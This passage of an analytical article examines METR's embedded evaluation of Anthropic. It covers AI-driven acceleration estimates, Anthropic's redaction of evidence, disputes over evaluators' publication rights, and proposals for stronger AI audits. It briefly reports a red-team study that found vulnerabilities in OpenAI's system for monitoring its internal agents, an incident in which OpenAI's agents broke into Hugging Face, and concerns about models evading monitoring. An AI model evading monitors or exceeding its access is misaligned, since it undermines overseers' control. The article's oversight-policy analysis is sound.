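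When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is only a correction. The choice of starting point also matters, because Anthropic's fairly slow period before late 2025 makes any later rise look steeper. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump.

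METR then asked how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It guessed, with what it called substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

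In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest single factor. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave these estimates very little weight, since an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for a training run.

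AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This summary is fair, but it omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer or a person can easily mark. METR had much less evidence about open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

### What Anthropic removed, and what METR could say about it

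METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it said Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they were meant to protect. The same terms covered the companion review of Anthropic's August report, where METR committed to describing every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

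These notes are worth having. A reader can tell which conclusions have visible support and which do not:

| METR's conclusion | Evidence readers can examine | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | The benchmark index and the alternative estimates | Other evidence behind METR's overall judgement |
| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | Some interviews and staff polls | Part of the evidence for weighing AI against other causes |
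| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration in the next year | Very little | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

Without the hidden evidence, the first conclusion would still be fairly well supported, because the public index gives almost the same number, but the last would not. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) calls the central finding significant and repeats that METR found no obvious bottleneck, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks. This is unfortunate, since policy for 2027 depends more on whether the acceleration will continue than on its exact size so far.

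METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team that saw it might have reached a different verdict. Brinsa quotes METR's comment that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### What a verdict is worth without its evidence

A reader who can't see the evidence has to treat the verdict itself as evidence, and its value then depends on how the evaluator behaves. Suppose a careful evaluator reports "low risk" in 95% of cases where the risk really is low and in 10% of cases where it is high. A verdict of "low" then has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and raises even odds to about 90%. Now suppose the reader suspects, with a probability of 20%, that the evaluator is a rubber stamp that would report "low" whatever it found. The likelihood ratio becomes:

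(0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2) = 0.96/0.28 = 3.4

| Verdict | Likelihood ratio if the reader trusts the evaluator | Likelihood ratio with a 20% chance of a rubber stamp | Resulting confidence in the verdict, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low risk" | 9.5 | 3.4 | 90% falls to 77% |
| "High risk" | 18 | 18 | 95% in both cases |

Suspecting that an evaluator is a rubber stamp is no reason to doubt a verdict of "high", because a rubber stamp never gives one. A reader who doubts METR's independence should therefore discount its agreement that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but has much less reason to discount its view that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The estimate of "about twice as fast" is harder to judge this way. It fit poorly with Anthropic's public claim of "not yet by a factor of 2", but a company preparing to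 sell shares may not mind investors hearing that its products are improving quickly.

The evaluators' earlier expectations are also informative. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who is on METR's technical staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Since most of these sceptics estimated a speed-up of 2 times after seeing the hidden evidence, that evidence was probably fairly strong. This inference is weaker than reading the evidence directly, and readers can make it only if the evaluators have published their earlier expectations.

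### The fight over publication rights

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier AI company admit "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. He wanted them to be free to release their main findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026), however, cited two people familiar with the private talks who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff might carry proprietary information to rivals. One of the people said the parties had discussed having laboratory employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from being embedded at two laboratories at once.

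Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't describe all of its work, because evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, findings and publication. Firms new to Anthropic had to let it review and approve their reports until they understood its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could disclose that it had made large cuts.

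Both replies leave the company some control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic's keeps a right of approval, whatever the reason for it, over reports by inexperienced evaluators, who are the least able to argue. OpenAI's gives up approval but keeps the right to redact. A contract that Reuters saw suggests that firmer terms are possible. According to Stan, the contract states that laboratories already using it let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent.

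The account rests on unnamed sources, and negotiators often open with more than they expect to get. OpenAI has also allowed embarrassing results to come out. METR's *Updates* lists a study from 22 October in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had let METR run a similar test on its own monitoring system in the spring.

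### Anthropic's policy of 15 October

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had employee-like access and would publish its own results. The company said it couldn't share everything publicly because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive. It offered a few evaluators deep access instead.

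IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives more detail. Six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic doesn't pay METR and can't veto publication, but it can require the evaluators to cut certain categories of information.

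The September promise is compatible with the November redactions if read narrowly, since METR published its key findings and nobody at Anthropic edited its conclusions. But most readers who heard "without editorial control" would not have expected the company to remove most of the best evidence. The November assessment had begun in August, before the new policy, and its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Limiting redaction to named categories would be an improvement if the categories are narrow, but "compute or training information" is not very narrow when the question is how quickly a company is improving its models.

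Anthropic compares the system to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks. Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, but they work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does. METR has no such power over Anthropic, and its influence comes largely from what it publishes, so the comparison is weak support for redaction.

### Accenture and the question of payment

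Besides METR, Anthropic works with the evaluator SecureBio, and in October it was in early discussions with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess their alignment, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

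Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that when Anthropic announced this, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later the company wrote that an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to withstand losing one client, but the unit that does the evaluations could come to depend on the work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in those businesses trusting the products.

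If Anthropic treats Accenture as a new firm, it would also keep the right to approve Accenture's reports. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, would then have less freedom to publish than the evaluator Anthropic doesn't pay. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

### Reasons to redact

The argument for secrecy is stronger here than for much of what developers withhold. If McCandlish is right that the redacted details could help other laboratories go faster, publishing them could worsen the danger METR was trying to measure. Evidence about how a model might evade monitoring, or which safeguards fail, could help people who want to misuse the model.

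A separate concern is that evaluators might leak confidential information. METR works with several competing companies, and attackers might see it as an easier target than any of them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

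Redaction does nothing about this second risk, because an evaluator who means to pass secrets to a rival won't put them in the public report. Confidentiality agreements, company laptops and limits on who sees what address it more directly. The measures that Reuters described could help, but employees may speak less freely when a colleague sits in on the interview. A rule against working at two laboratories at once would also make a study like the Frontier Risk Report, which covered four, much harder to staff.

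### Cotra's argument for open evidence

Before the November assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. The views were her own, not METR's. She wrote that nobody yet had settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' safety claims were mostly too vague to verify or disprove, so it was premature to talk of auditing them. She thought evaluators should instead investigate the open questions and show their data, as scientists do.

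Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn about each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which legal and social barriers between competitors now make hard to do in private. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than AI companies' employees from faster development, could take part in setting standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will notice.

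The third benefit addresses the rubber-stamp problem. A reader who could inspect the evaluator's work might lower the 20% suspicion in the calculation above to almost nothing, and a verdict of "low risk" would regain most of its value.

Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Her example of a good compromise is METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Readers of the November assessment could not interpret its findings that well.

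The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different evidence in mind. Details of how a company monitors its agents, or how often they break rules, would help rivals to be safer and give them little commercial advantage, whereas details of training methods would help rivals develop AI faster. A policy that published the safety details and redacted the training methods would satisfy much of Cotra's argument. But a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a laboratory regards as crucial property can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

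### Gyges's case against METR

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to stand aside under the rules for financial auditors, who can't examine the books of someone they have lived with or dated.

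METR is more financially independent than most auditors, whose clients pay them. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier laboratories. But it does use many free tokens from these companies, for its general research as well as its evaluations, and that research could become more expensive if a company stopped supplying them.

The complaint about staffing is somewhat weaker than when Gyges made it in September. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, and it now has six people at Anthropic, still a small team to watch a company with so many projects. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

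Gyges is right about authority, because METR has access only with Anthropic's consent. If METR finds something alarming, the main thing it can do is publish a harsh report. METR itself wrote in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

The record is more favourable to METR on the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. It found that a survey couldn't support Anthropic's conclusion in February, disputed the early-warning threshold in November and told readers how much had been redacted. An evaluator set on pleasing Anthropic would have done none of this. But METR has not yet disagreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk is acceptably low, and outsiders can't tell whether that is because the conclusion has been right each time.

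### Proposals for stronger audits

Reformers disagree about which of the six powers to take away from the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), a paper led by Miles Brundage of the nonprofit AVERI, mainly proposes changing how evaluators describe their access. Its four assurance levels range from an audit of limited duration to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Readers would learn more from a published level than from the word "independent", which now covers both a week with a chatbot and eleven weeks with internal records. But the level wouldn't show them any evidence, and a company could still choose a low one.

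Supporters of independent verification organisations want governments to license private bodies that would check developers against publicly agreed goals. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, a power no authority has over evaluators now. Some versions of the proposal would also give verified developers some protection in lawsuits. This would encourage developers to take part, but if they could choose their own verifier, the verifiers would have a reason to compete by being easy to satisfy.

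Illinois has gone further than either proposal by making audits compulsory. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It goes beyond the published safety frameworks that California and New York require. A yearly duty would end the silent exit, because missing an audit would breach the law. Its value will depend on the other powers, especially whether the public can read the auditors' findings. The 2028 start is also a long way off if METR is right about the pace of progress.

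Encrypted testing of the kind used in the double-blind pilot is little help with an investigation that relies on interviews and company records.

Lawmakers could instead read the evidence themselves. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should ask for METR's full assessment, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Members could then check whether the redacted evidence supports the verdict without publishing Anthropic's methods, much as a court can examine trade secrets under seal. They would need expert help to interpret evidence that METR and Anthropic's own researchers are still unsure about.

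A government can compel access and doesn't need to stay on good terms with the companies it examines, but it can be secretive too. The US government's framework for testing AI models is largely unpublished, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued over it. As long as the framework stays private, outsiders can't tell how hard the tests are or what it means for a model to pass them.
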